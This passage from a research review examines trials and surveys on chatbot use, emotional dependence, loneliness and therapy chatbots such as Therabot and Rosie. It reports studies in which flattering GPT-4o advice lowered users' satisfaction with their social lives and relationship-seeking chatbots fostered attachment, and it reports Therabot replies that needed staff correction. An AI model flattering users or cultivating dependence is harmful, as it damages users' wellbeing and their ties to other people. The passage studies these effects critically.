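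The type of conversation did affect whether people preferred to discuss personal issues with a human or an AI, which participants were asked at the start and end of the trial. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that after a month of personal conversations, preference for humans had fallen by 10.3% and preference for AI had risen by 11.6%. In the open-ended groups, preference for humans fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%, while the non-personal groups hardly changed. Those groups also used ChatGPT every day, so the difference probably comes from what people talked about rather than from daily use.

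People can state a preference without being dependent. After a month of discussing their lives with ChatGPT, they may have learned that it's better at this than they expected. The shift would matter more if they then confided less in friends, but the assigned topics had no detectable effect on how much people socialised. Four weeks may be too short for a change in preference to affect friendships.

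### Why heavy users did worse

Most participants used ChatGPT for little more than the required 140 minutes over the four weeks, but a few used it far longer. The heaviest users socialised less by the end than at the start, and their dependence and problematic use had increased. Fang and colleagues also found that people who used it more were lonelier at the end.

Some participants chose to use the chatbot heavily rather than being assigned to, and their reasons for doing so may also explain their results. Lonelier people may turn to a chatbot more, which would produce the same pattern even if the chatbot had no effect on them.

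People who socialised less at the start used ChatGPT for slightly longer (a correlation of −0.09), which is weak evidence of this self-selection. Longer use was more strongly correlated with a decline in socialising (−0.217). People who socialised little at the start also tended to socialise more by the end, probably because extreme scores tend to move back towards the average. Adjusting for starting scores therefore slightly strengthens the correlation between longer use and decline, to about −0.225.

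The participants' starting points do not explain why heavy users did worse, but something that happened during the month still could. If someone's relationship ended in the second week, they might see fewer people and talk to ChatGPT more, and a questionnaire from the first day would not record the breakup. To find out whether the extra hours made people worse off, researchers would have to assign different amounts of use at random.

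Repeated surveys can at least show which change tends to come first. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year. On a broad measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more for company, but chatbot use did not significantly predict lower connection. On a single question about emotional isolation, more use did predict more loneliness. Dunn calls this second finding the more surprising one in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Because it depends on one question in an exploratory study, the evidence that chatbots make people lonely is weaker than the evidence that lonely people seek out chatbots.

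People also respond differently to the same chatbot. Li, Ngo and colleagues matched 168 people's survey answers to their ChatGPT histories and found that those more anxious about close relationships engaged with ChatGPT more emotionally and were more likely to take its suggestions.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they wanted to share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support above a human's. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, whether or not they had wanted it at first. A trial that assigns everyone to a chatbot may therefore underestimate how much it appeals to people who seek it out.

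### Emotional use outside the trial

To study people who had chosen to use ChatGPT, Phang and colleagues used language models to check more than 3 million conversations for 25 emotional signs, such as loneliness, a request for support or ChatGPT calling the user by a pet name. No human read the conversations. The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's spoken conversation feature, and compared a random sample of its users with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

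They then looked more closely at about 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English. Most of these users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. In the top tenth, the signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. Over three months, most users' rates stayed flat or fell, but a small group's rose. The researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or events in those users' lives caused the increase.

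The team also surveyed users and received 4,076 replies. Only a minority in either group considered ChatGPT a friend, though power users were slightly more likely to. Among about 400 people with both survey answers and classifier results, those who called it a friend showed more emotional signs in their conversations.

These findings describe voice users, so they can't show how common emotional use is among all ChatGPT users. But a trial could easily miss harm concentrated in a similarly small group. If 0.15% of users show heightened attachment, as OpenAI later estimated, a random sample of 981 people would include only one or two of them.

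Comparing the two studies also shows that usage data can mislead about whether voice makes people emotional. In a preliminary analysis of 398,707 conversations, most of the emotional signs were three to ten times as common in voice as in text. But when the trial assigned voice at random, its users showed no clear increase in emotional signs. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want emotional contact tend to choose voice.

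### Use as a dose and use as a warning sign

Researchers disagree about whether heavy engagement is good or bad. Those who study therapy apps treat use as the dose of treatment, so they usually worry that people will drop out too soon to benefit. Those who study dependence treat heavy use as a warning sign. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, cites studies that link signs of emotional dependence to high usage.

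In a week-long experiment with a companion chatbot, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that loneliness fell more among people who sent more messages, the opposite of the pattern in the four-week trial. The result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046), and message length made no difference. As in the four-week trial, participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so those who were already enjoying the chats may have sent more messages.

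Judging a chatbot by hours of use can lead to a different conclusion from judging it by users' symptoms. In an invented example, Anna and Ben both start with a PHQ-9 depression score of 16 and spend 20 hours with a chatbot in the first month. Anna's score falls to 10 that month and to 8 in the second, when she uses the chatbot for only 5 hours. Ben's score falls to 14 in the first month and stays there in the second, although he uses the chatbot for 40 hours. A company that measures success by hours of use would prefer Ben's result and might count Anna as a customer it was losing.

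Four measures could help to separate these cases:

| Measure | Use works like a dose | Use has become dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of use | A particular problem, with an end in view | Any low mood, or escape from other people |
| Distress when stopping | Little, or brief | Marked, and relieved by going back |
| Time with other people | Stable or rising | Falling as use rises |
| Symptom change per hour of use | Clear improvement | Little or none, despite more hours |

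There is some evidence that people's purpose in using AI matters. In the follow-up by Suh and colleagues, people's scores for problematic use correlated at 0.69 with using AI for emotional purposes and at 0.44 with how often they used it. If all these scores followed a bell curve, the 10% of people who used AI most often would include about 29% of the 10% with the most problematic use. The 10% with the strongest emotional purpose would include about 46% of them.

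The comparison probably overstates how much purpose matters relative to frequency. The questions about emotional purpose covered using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties, and the original problematic-use scale also covers turning to the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety. Some of the correlation may therefore come from asking nearly the same thing twice. The measure of frequency was also too coarse to distinguish ten minutes of use a day from five hours, because its highest answer was "multiple times per day".

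Purpose alone also can't settle the matter, because therapy apps are meant for managing feelings. A study of older adults in Guangzhou, *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, found that people who used AI for company were less lonely. But among those users, the more emotionally dependent ones were lonelier, even after the researchers adjusted for how often they used it. The study surveyed people only once, so it can't show whether dependence made anyone lonelier.

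Distress when stopping is closer to what dependence means, but it's hard to observe while the chatbot is always available. Researchers can either ask people to imagine losing access or take access away. They also need to measure time with other people at the start of a study, since someone who has two friends at the end may have had two at the start.

Symptom change per hour is the most direct test of whether the effect of chatbot use depends on the amount, but it can mislead, because someone who recovers on their own after one hour with a chatbot will show a large improvement per hour. Researchers would therefore need to compare groups assigned to different amounts of use. The OpenAI and MIT trial could not compare symptom change this way, because it assigned everyone the same minimum use and had no depression or anxiety scale among its main outcomes.

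None of these measures is visible in a single reply. If Anna and Ben both write that they have had a bad day, the same sensible, kind answer would suit either of them. The therapists who read chatbot logs for *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* expected long-term users to become attached and to lose social skills, and one spoke of "addiction territory". They based this prediction on their experience with patients, since the logs could not show it.

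### Could a classifier detect dependence from transcripts?

However, a developer can scan whole conversations, not just single replies, for signs of dependence and link them to a user's account over months, as OpenAI did with its power users. These signs include users saying they are dependent or coming back every night. A classifier can check millions of accounts, including those of people who wouldn't answer a questionnaire.

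*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used this approach on 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Among other things, its classifier rated "reliance and dependency" as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe meant that the user seemed unable to function without the AI, for instance if they wrote that they couldn't get through the day without it. The researchers told the classifier not to equate extensive use with dependency.

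The researchers checked the classifiers against human labels, and more than 95% of the ratings were within one level. This is a weak test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of the human label in all but the severe cases, which matter most. The human labellers also saw only the transcript, so agreement with them can't show whether the user was dependent.

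Because of privacy limits, Sharma and colleagues could examine only one conversation at a time. A developer that tracks accounts could follow a user across conversations, but would still need questionnaires to learn about the user's distress and time with other people. A user who stops sending messages may have recovered, got worse or moved to a rival chatbot. Thumbs-up ratings can't replace this information, because in feedback data, users gave above-average approval to conversations that the researchers judged likely to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions.

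To find out how many dependent users a classifier misses, researchers would have to question some of the users it had not flagged, and they would need good questions. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults' own accounts of their dependence on AI did not match some of the existing scales, particularly the items about time. *Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence* (Wei, Chueng and Liu, 2026) presents a five-question scale, tested with 5,855 people, that aims to separate emotional dependence from time spent. A classifier trained to reproduce a poor scale would repeat the scale's mistakes on many more people.

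The objection is therefore partly right. Once researchers have checked a classifier against what users report, a developer could use it to monitor everyone and survey only a sample. The four-week trial recorded both the conversations and the dependence scores of the same 981 people, so as a first check, researchers could use its data to test whether emotional signs in the first two weeks predict dependence at the end better than minutes of use do. Phang and colleagues leave open whether any measure based on individual conversations can predict longer-term effects, and they warn that some harms "may not be discernible from interactions with the model alone".

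## Experiments that change the exposure: relationship-seeking models and two weeks without AI

Participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial chose how long to use the chatbot, so the trial could not show whether heavy use made them worse off. Other experiments assign the exposure at random. Researchers can give everyone the same amount of conversation and vary the chatbot's character, which isolates the effect of that character. They can also ask people to start or stop using chatbots, which tests the effect of use as a whole but doesn't show which part of it matters.

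### A dial for friendliness

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship with its user. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, simulates emotion, claims to have had personal experiences, confides in the user and acts as if it were invested in them.

Simply instructing a chatbot to be warm would have been unreliable, because a participant could undo the instruction by asking it to behave more like a tool. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute among others, changed the model's internal calculations instead. A language model represents a conversation as long lists of numbers, which it transforms layer by layer into a reply. Using thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one reserved, the team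 found a list of numbers v that makes the friendlier reply more likely when added at a certain layer, and the reserved one more likely when subtracted. If h is what the layer normally produces, the altered model continues with

h + λv

The multiplier λ controls how relationship-seeking the model is. At 0 the model is Meta's ordinary Llama 3.1 70B, and the trial used the settings −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. In a preliminary study, 297 people confirmed that the chatbot seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, while its replies stayed coherent. The model's score on tests of sycophancy also rose, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, so some of the trial's effects may come from the chatbot agreeing with people rather than seeking a relationship with them.

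In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults were to talk to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About 91% of those who began the conversations finished, with no difference between the groups. The trial also randomly assigned people to discuss emotional matters or debate UK policy, and to use a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. The emotional topics covered health, careers and relationships, as in the institute's single-session trial of GPT-4o. Another 1,506 people had one session and answered questions again about a month later.

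### Appeal without benefit

The table compares the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) with the reserved ones (λ below 0). The ratings use scales from 0 to 100, and the health scores are in standard deviations.

| Measure | Relationship-seeking minus reserved | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot is | +7.4 | Lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it is | +0.2 (no clear difference) | Gap stayed the same |
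| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell in both groups, faster with friendly versions |
| Sadness when the week's chats end | +6.0 | Rose in both groups, faster with friendly versions |
| Intention to seek AI company in future | +5.8 | Compared at the end, adjusted for the start |
| Emotional health | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) | Compared at the end, adjusted for the start |
| Social health | +0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) | Compared at the end, adjusted for the start |

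Over time, people liked the friendly versions less and the reserved ones more. Yet those with friendly versions grew sadder each week when the conversations ended, and by the end they were more interested in future AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as "wanting" increasing while "liking" falls, a pattern known from research on addiction. They found that 23% of participants liked their chatbot less over time while becoming sadder about saying goodbye each week. Friendly versions raised that share by about four percentage points.

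The researchers call this figure a "number needed to harm", which is too strong. They classified people by the direction of their trends, however slight, and ratings that start higher have more room to fall. The sadness also rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, and missing a pleasant daily routine falls short of emotional dependence.

The trial measured emotional health with questions on depression, anxiety and general well-being, and social health with questions on loneliness and social connection. Neither depended detectably on how friendly the chatbot was, and the interval for emotional health excludes an average effect larger than a twentieth of a standard deviation. After a month, people with a more appealing chatbot were about as healthy on average as people with a less appealing one, so the trial is not evidence that warmth harms the average user.

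The subject of the conversations made a small difference. People who discussed emotional matters ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who debated policy. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the emotional group would score worse than a random person from the policy group about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were the same. The emotional group ended no different from people who had only one session, while the policy group ended slightly better. This suggests that the emotional conversations failed to help rather than caused harm. But people were not randomly assigned to the studies, and the published interval for the policy group's improvement (0.08 to 0.25, around an estimate of 0.09) must contain a mistake.

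### Three weeks of flattering advice

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that is closer to psychological advice. The researchers assigned 1,364 US adults to a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas over three weeks. The researchers chose situations in which the person might be acting unwisely, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because uncritical support could do the most damage there.

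After each session, people who used the flattering version felt more understood than those who used the neutral one, found the conversation more helpful and were more inclined to follow the advice. But over the three weeks they were less satisfied with their social lives, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, a gap equivalent to one person in five answering one point lower. They did not spend less time with other people, and their mood did not differ detectably from the neutral group's.

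The difference in satisfaction is modest, and it comes from a measure the researchers listed in advance as exploratory. They suggest that people began to judge friends and family against a listener who always understands. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the chatbot. In the flattering group, the gap was 0.13 points. This fits their explanation but can't confirm it, because the researchers randomized the chatbot's style, not how understood people felt.

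Users might not avoid the flattering version even if they could. When another 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% preferred to continue with the flattering one. These people tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

### Two weeks without AI

While these trials varied the chatbot's manner, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of use itself by taking AI away from people who already relied on it. The study randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days (306 people) or one day (319 people). A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device.

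During the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group (β = −0.099, p = 0.028). Two weeks after the 14-day group could use AI again, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person from the 14-day group would be the lonelier one about 47% of the time during the experiment and 45% at follow-up. The 14-day group also met more people in person, by 0.18 standard deviations, and felt better supported. Mood and general well-being did not detectably change.

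The p-value implies an interval from about 0.01 to 0.19 for the first result, so the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to nearly twice the estimate. The larger figure at follow-up doesn't show that the benefit grew, because only 442 people answered and the researchers used a different statistical method. The 14-day group also reported using AI less than the others at follow-up, although the ChatGPT records some participants shared showed no clear difference.

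Participants knew they had given up AI, and some may have expected to feel more sociable without it. The control group abstained for a single day to reduce this problem, but participants still knew how long they had been asked to abstain. By the end of the two weeks, 26% of the control group had dropped out, compared with 14% of the 14-day group, probably because the 14-day group received $80 for complying and the control group less than $6. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they reweighted the data for dropout, but reweighting corrects only for differences they had measured. Since everyone had to be willing to go without AI for $40 a week, the most dependent users probably never joined.

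Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of participants, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations, so the experiment doesn't test psychological advice. It does suggest how a chatbot could affect people without giving such advice. In 7.7% of the 14-day group's written answers, people described asking someone a question they would otherwise have put to an AI, such as asking a relative for a recipe. In 18.8% of answers, they described seeking out more contact in general, and in 42.3% they reported little or no change. Somebody who asks ChatGPT about a quarrel instead of asking a friend might miss out on contact in the same way, but the experiment doesn't show how often this happens.

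People who had been using ChatGPT for longer benefited more from the break, but daily hours made no difference. If more hours of use did more harm, the heaviest users should have gained most from stopping. This is a reason to be cautious about the link between heavy use and loneliness in the OpenAI and MIT trial, though people in the break study reported their own hours and may have misjudged them.

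### A month of added conversations

The opposite experiment is to ask people to confide in AI more often. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a random half of their French participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual, a comparison that the OpenAI and MIT trial lacked. The added conversations made people lonelier, lowered their mood and life satisfaction, and led them to eat more dinners alone.

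*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that, in a sample of 12,365, the group asked to talk to AI found these conversations more pleasant, on average, than the control group did. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that a chatbot may sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving someone less inclined to go out or call a friend.

A reliable effect in a trial this large can still be small. The registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), lists a planned sample of 10,000 people and a smallest reliably detectable effect of 0.06 standard deviations. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, with only 183 participants, could not have reliably detected an effect that small.

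The French trial also can't separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of the assignment. Being told to discuss personal matters every day might make people dwell on their problems, whoever or whatever they talk to. A third group that wrote a diary every day would have tested this. The researchers never saw the conversations, so they couldn't check whether people who got better replies had better outcomes.

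Still, the results of the French and American trials are consistent. Loneliness rose when people added AI conversations and fell when they stopped using AI, although the added conversations were personal and the use they gave up was mostly practical.

### A year of surveys

None of these experiments lasted longer than about a month. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn) followed people for a year but did not change their chatbot use. Of its 2,149 participants, 979 completed all four surveys (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). In each survey, 26 to 30% had recently used a chatbot for social purposes, which included asking for advice on life decisions.

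Chatbot use predicted emotional isolation but not weaker social connection. Dunn suggested to the Association for Psychological Science that this is because a person's sense of social connection is a stable part of their self-image, which a chatbot would hardly alter in four months, whereas feelings of isolation shift more easily. That is plausible, but isolation was measured with a single question, which is also more prone to chance error than a set of questions.

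Something else could still have caused both the chatbot use and the isolation. The researchers asked about one obvious candidate, major life events. According to Hedrih, a breakup tended to precede a weaker sense of connection but not heavier chatbot use, so breakups are unlikely to explain the link. An illness or a long period of stress at work could still explain it.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were still heavily engaged had lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with others in person. But heavy engagement at the start predicted well-being a year later only indirectly, through engagement and human contact at the second survey. Because the researchers measured these at the same time as well-being,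 the order of events is unclear, and people may equally have turned to the chatbot because they were seeing less of others.

### Could reply ratings have predicted these effects?

A small experiment at the University of British Columbia is the clearest example of a reply-level score failing to show how users fare over time. Researchers assigned 296 first-semester students to text an unfamiliar fellow student, chat with a supportive AI called Sam, or write a one-sentence diary entry every day for two weeks, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' messages, but only the students who texted another student became less lonely. Chatting with Sam was no better for loneliness than keeping the diary.

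A grader who scored the messages for empathy would have recommended Sam. In Prentice's terms, the empathy score failed as a surrogate because knowing who the students were texting added information that the score did not contain. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, thinks the missing part is the chance to support someone in return. Empathy scores could still be useful for choosing between two chatbots, since neither would give the user that chance. Sam relieved negative mood in the short term, and *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* also found relief when it measured people soon after a conversation, so a test of short-term effects alone would have favoured the chatbot.

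For the relationship-seeking models, users' ratings would have misled a developer in a different way. Developers often train models on people's preferences after a single conversation, when the friendly versions had their largest lead. A model judge that scored the replies for relationship-seeking would have done better, because people became more attached to the friendly versions. But attachment peaked at λ = 0.5 and was lower at 1, where the chatbot's affectionate replies seem to have put people off. The judge's score kept rising, so a developer relying on it would have picked the wrong version as most likely to create attachment. The team estimated that the typical model released in 2025 had a λ of about 0.3, fairly close to the peak.

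A reply-level score would have worked best in the trial of flattering advice. Ibrahim and colleagues used a model judge to confirm that the flattering version affirmed users more than the others did, and the same check before release would have identified the version that lowered people's satisfaction with their social lives. But the developer would have had to know to measure affirmation, and to trust that score over users' reports that this version was the most helpful. It took a trial to show that the affirming version made people less satisfied with their friends.

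No obvious score for chatbot replies would have predicted the results of the two weeks without AI. If people were lonelier because they asked a chatbot instead of a colleague or a relative, the problem was not in the answers. A clear, correct recipe deserves full marks, but the better a chatbot's recipes are, the less reason people have to call a relative for one.

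## Clinical trials with symptom scores: Therabot and a year-long trial with mothers

The experiments described so far mostly recruited people from the general population and measured loneliness, mood or well-being, whereas clinical trials usually recruit people who are ill or at risk and measure their symptoms. Therabot was tested in the best-known clinical trial of a generative chatbot, meaning one that composes its own replies instead of choosing them from a script. Michael Heinz, a psychiatrist, and Nicholas Jacobson began developing it at Dartmouth College in 2019, using expert therapist-patient dialogues based on CBT. VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) calls it the first generative mental health chatbot to show clinical results in a published trial.

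### Eight weeks with Therabot

Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, tested Therabot with 210 American adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had clinically significant symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. For the first four weeks, the app prompted the Therabot group every day to start a conversation. For the next four, they could keep using it without prompts.

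*Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that depression scores fell in both groups of the Therabot trial, and fell further with Therabot. It also compares the trial with a later one.

| Average fall in depression score | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | 6.13 | 2.63 | 3.50 |
| After 8 weeks | 7.93 | 4.22 | 3.71 |

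News reports usually give a different figure, the change within the Therabot group. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders* reported that symptoms fell by 51% in users with depression, 31% in those with anxiety and 19% in those at risk of an eating disorder. These percentages include improvement that would have happened anyway. For depression that share was large, since people on the waiting list improved 43% as much as the Therabot group after four weeks and 53% as much after eight.

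About 95% of the Therabot group used the chatbot. On average they sent 260 messages on 24 different days and spent 6.18 hours on it, or about 15 minutes on each day of use. These averages probably cover the whole study, though they are usually quoted for the first four weeks, because at least one person used Therabot on 60 days.

Participants also rated their alliance with Therabot at 3.59 on average, which Heinz and colleagues describe as similar to ratings in ordinary outpatient therapy. On a seven-point scale, participants gave Therabot 5.30 for satisfaction and 4.90 for similarity to a real therapist.

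### The staff behind the chatbot

During the Therabot trial, Jacobson personally monitored all the messages for problematic replies, according to MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety*. Staff stepped in 15 times because of safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts. They also corrected inappropriate replies 13 times, such as when Therabot gave medical advice.

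Staff made only 13 corrections, although about 100 people sent roughly 26,000 messages (an average of 260 each). If Therabot answered each message once, staff corrected about one reply in 2,000, or 0.05%. That is close to the 0.09% of replies that researchers judged potentially harmful in the UK trial of GPT-4o's advice, though the two teams applied different standards. Someone who knew only the 0.05% figure might conclude that Therabot hardly needed supervision.

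Counted per person, the staff made more than one intervention for every four participants (28 in a group of 106), although some people may have needed several. Most of these interventions were not prompted by a bad reply. A person who says they want to die may need someone to call them even if the chatbot's answer is impeccable.

The result therefore applies to a service that combined Therabot with clinicians who watched for trouble. This matters less for the average benefit than for safety. Suppose that all 28 interventions reached different people and each lowered that person's depression score by 5 points. Together they would have lowered the group's average by

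28 × 5 / 106 ≈ 1.3

points, well under half of the 3.5-point difference. But if a call from a clinician prevented one suicide attempt, the trial would record no attempt, and readers might wrongly credit the chatbot. To find out how safe Therabot is by itself, researchers would have to leave people in crisis without that call, which no ethics committee should allow.

Offering the same supervision to the public would take a large staff. If 100,000 people with similar symptoms used Therabot for as long as the participants did, and disclosed suicidal thoughts and similar concerns at the same rate, staff would need to make about 14,000 safety contacts.

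The trial was also too small to rule out harm to a minority. If 7% of people on the waiting list had reliably deteriorated (about the rate on the short scales in the UK trial), the margin of error on the difference between the groups would have been about 7 percentage points. Therabot could then have doubled the rate of deterioration without the researchers being able to tell.

Therabot's developers are cautious too. According to MedPath, Heinz stressed that no generative AI is "ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health care". Jacobson said the trial did not validate the many commercial therapy apps. He thinks most of them lack both Therabot's training in evidence-based practice and researchers to monitor conversations. In a Valley News story that VTDigger republished in August 2026, Heinz described using the chatbot alongside a human therapist to help patients through exercises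 between sessions, such as facing something they fear.

### What a waiting list leaves out

The control group spent four weeks on a waiting list, knowing they were getting no treatment. The Therabot group got a new technology, daily reminders to attend to their mental health and hours of conversation, and they knew clinicians were reading along. Any of these could lower a depression score, and the trial can't separate their effects from those of the therapy. Hope alone might account for part of the difference, since participants rated their own symptoms. People on the waiting list may also have done worse than people who were not in a trial, because someone who expects treatment in a few weeks has a reason to put off looking for help elsewhere. A daily chat about hobbies, like the single one in the UK trial of GPT-4o's advice, would have been a more informative comparison.

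Heinz and colleagues largely accept the point, and call for a trial with an active control and for a comparison with the same amount of in-person therapy. The waiting-list comparison is also defensible. Jacobson says in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. If the alternative to Therabot is no treatment, researchers should compare it with no treatment, and patients may not care whether they got better through CBT techniques or attention.

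This defence is weaker now than when the trial began. Someone who can't get a therapist today can use ChatGPT for free, so the practical question is whether a specialised chatbot is better than ChatGPT.

Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in a pilot trial, reported in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. They randomly assigned adults who were not in psychiatric treatment to one of three groups. Forty-four had nine sessions over three weeks with ChatMind, a chatbot that follows solution-focused therapy, in which the client looks for small practical steps towards a goal. Another 60 had nine conversations with ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. The remaining 43 only filled in questionnaires.

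PHQ-9 depression scores fell 2.67 points more with ChatMind and 2.47 points more with ChatGPT than in the questionnaire group. Both differences are statistically significant, but smaller than the 3.3 points that Kuta and colleagues cite as the smallest change that matters to patients. Therabot's 3.5 points is just above that threshold. Neither ChatMind nor ChatGPT had a significant effect on a second depression scale.

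ChatMind and ChatGPT differed by only 0.19 points. The 95% interval runs from 2.59 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.20 in ChatGPT's, so the trial doesn't show that they are equally good. It also lost many participants. According to the text, 92 of the 147 completed the follow-up, but a table in the same paper lists only 71 who didn't drop out. Still, the trial doesn't support the idea that a chatbot needs a therapeutic method to lower depression scores over three weeks. ChatGPT's effect could come from good advice or from attention and expectation, which a waiting list doesn't control for.

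ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a much larger trial, in which researchers assigned 995 distressed university students to 12 weeks with a conversational AI platform, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. When treatment ended, anxiety scores on the GAD-7 were 2.17 points lower with the AI than with group therapy, and three months later they were still 1.65 points lower.

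The AI group also ended 2.15 points below the waiting list, which means that group therapy did no better for anxiety than waiting. So although group therapy looks like the active control the Therabot trial lacked, outperforming it on anxiety was no harder than outperforming no treatment. The comparison is more informative for depression, because group therapy did help with that at first. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, which appears to analyse the same trial, reports that 46.5% of the AI users who started in the clinical range for depression were below it after treatment, compared with 26.4% in group therapy.

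Reviews that pool trials also suggest that chatbots look better against weak comparisons. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* found that chatbots reduced anxiety by 0.28 standard deviations compared with passive controls such as waiting lists, and by 0.18 compared with active ones, though this difference could be due to chance. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review of trials with students, found that chatbots reduced depression by 0.41 standard deviations compared with inactive or minimal controls. It found no reliable benefit over other conversational programs, but it had only two such comparisons, and their combined result was compatible with anything from a sizeable advantage to a large disadvantage.

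Participants in a waiting-list trial always know which group they are in, but a trial that compares two chatbots can hide this from them. The trial in *Safety and User Experience* randomly gave 160 adults either the scripted version of Woebot, an older therapy chatbot, or a version with generative elements. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew who had which version. This design isolates the effect of the generative elements, but the trial lasted only two weeks and had no follow-up, so it can't show whether a benefit lasts or dependence develops.

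*Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* reports a trial of Wysa, another mental health chatbot, with patients waiting for talking therapy on the National Health Service in London. The team screened 2,161 patients, but only 76 entered the trial and 30 of those were lost before the end. Over 12 weeks, depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. With 46 people left, the trial could have missed a worthwhile benefit, but without a comparison group, researchers would have credited Wysa with the whole 2.62 points.

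### A year with Rosie

Most of these trials ended within three months. A 2024 review by Zhong and colleagues, which SmarterArticles cites, found that chatbots had no substantial effect on depression or anxiety three months after treatment. The student trial is more encouraging on this point, but neither study can show how a year of access affects users.

Researchers tested this with Rosie, a chatbot for pregnant women and new mothers, and published the results in JAMA Network Open in autumn 2026. Gallagher reports that they enrolled 400 people from racial and ethnic minority groups across the United States between October 2023 and December 2024. Yesil (2026) adds in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* that half were caring for an infant and the others were pregnant. The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to use Rosie and the other half to a book club that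 sent them a children's book every month.

After 12 months, the Rosie group's anxiety score was 0.10 points higher than the book club's on the GAD-7 (95% interval from 0.77 lower to 0.96 higher). The Rosie group's depression score was 0.23 points lower on the PHQ-9 (95% interval from 1.05 lower to 0.59 higher). Rosie also made no detectable difference to sleep, contraception, postpartum check-ups or emergency department visits.

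Low use remains a possible explanation. In the Rosie group, 98.4% asked at least one question, but that doesn't show that they used the chatbot regularly over the year. Some may also have asked questions for the money, because the researchers paid participants $0.50 per question, up to $45. When a hospital in Pennsylvania gave 290 new mothers a text-message chatbot, 98.6% interacted with it at least once but only 52% asked it a question.

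Suppose that only a quarter of the Rosie group used it seriously and the others got nothing from it. The interval allows an average benefit of up to 1.05 points on the PHQ-9, so the serious users could have gained as much as

1.05 / 0.25 = 4.2

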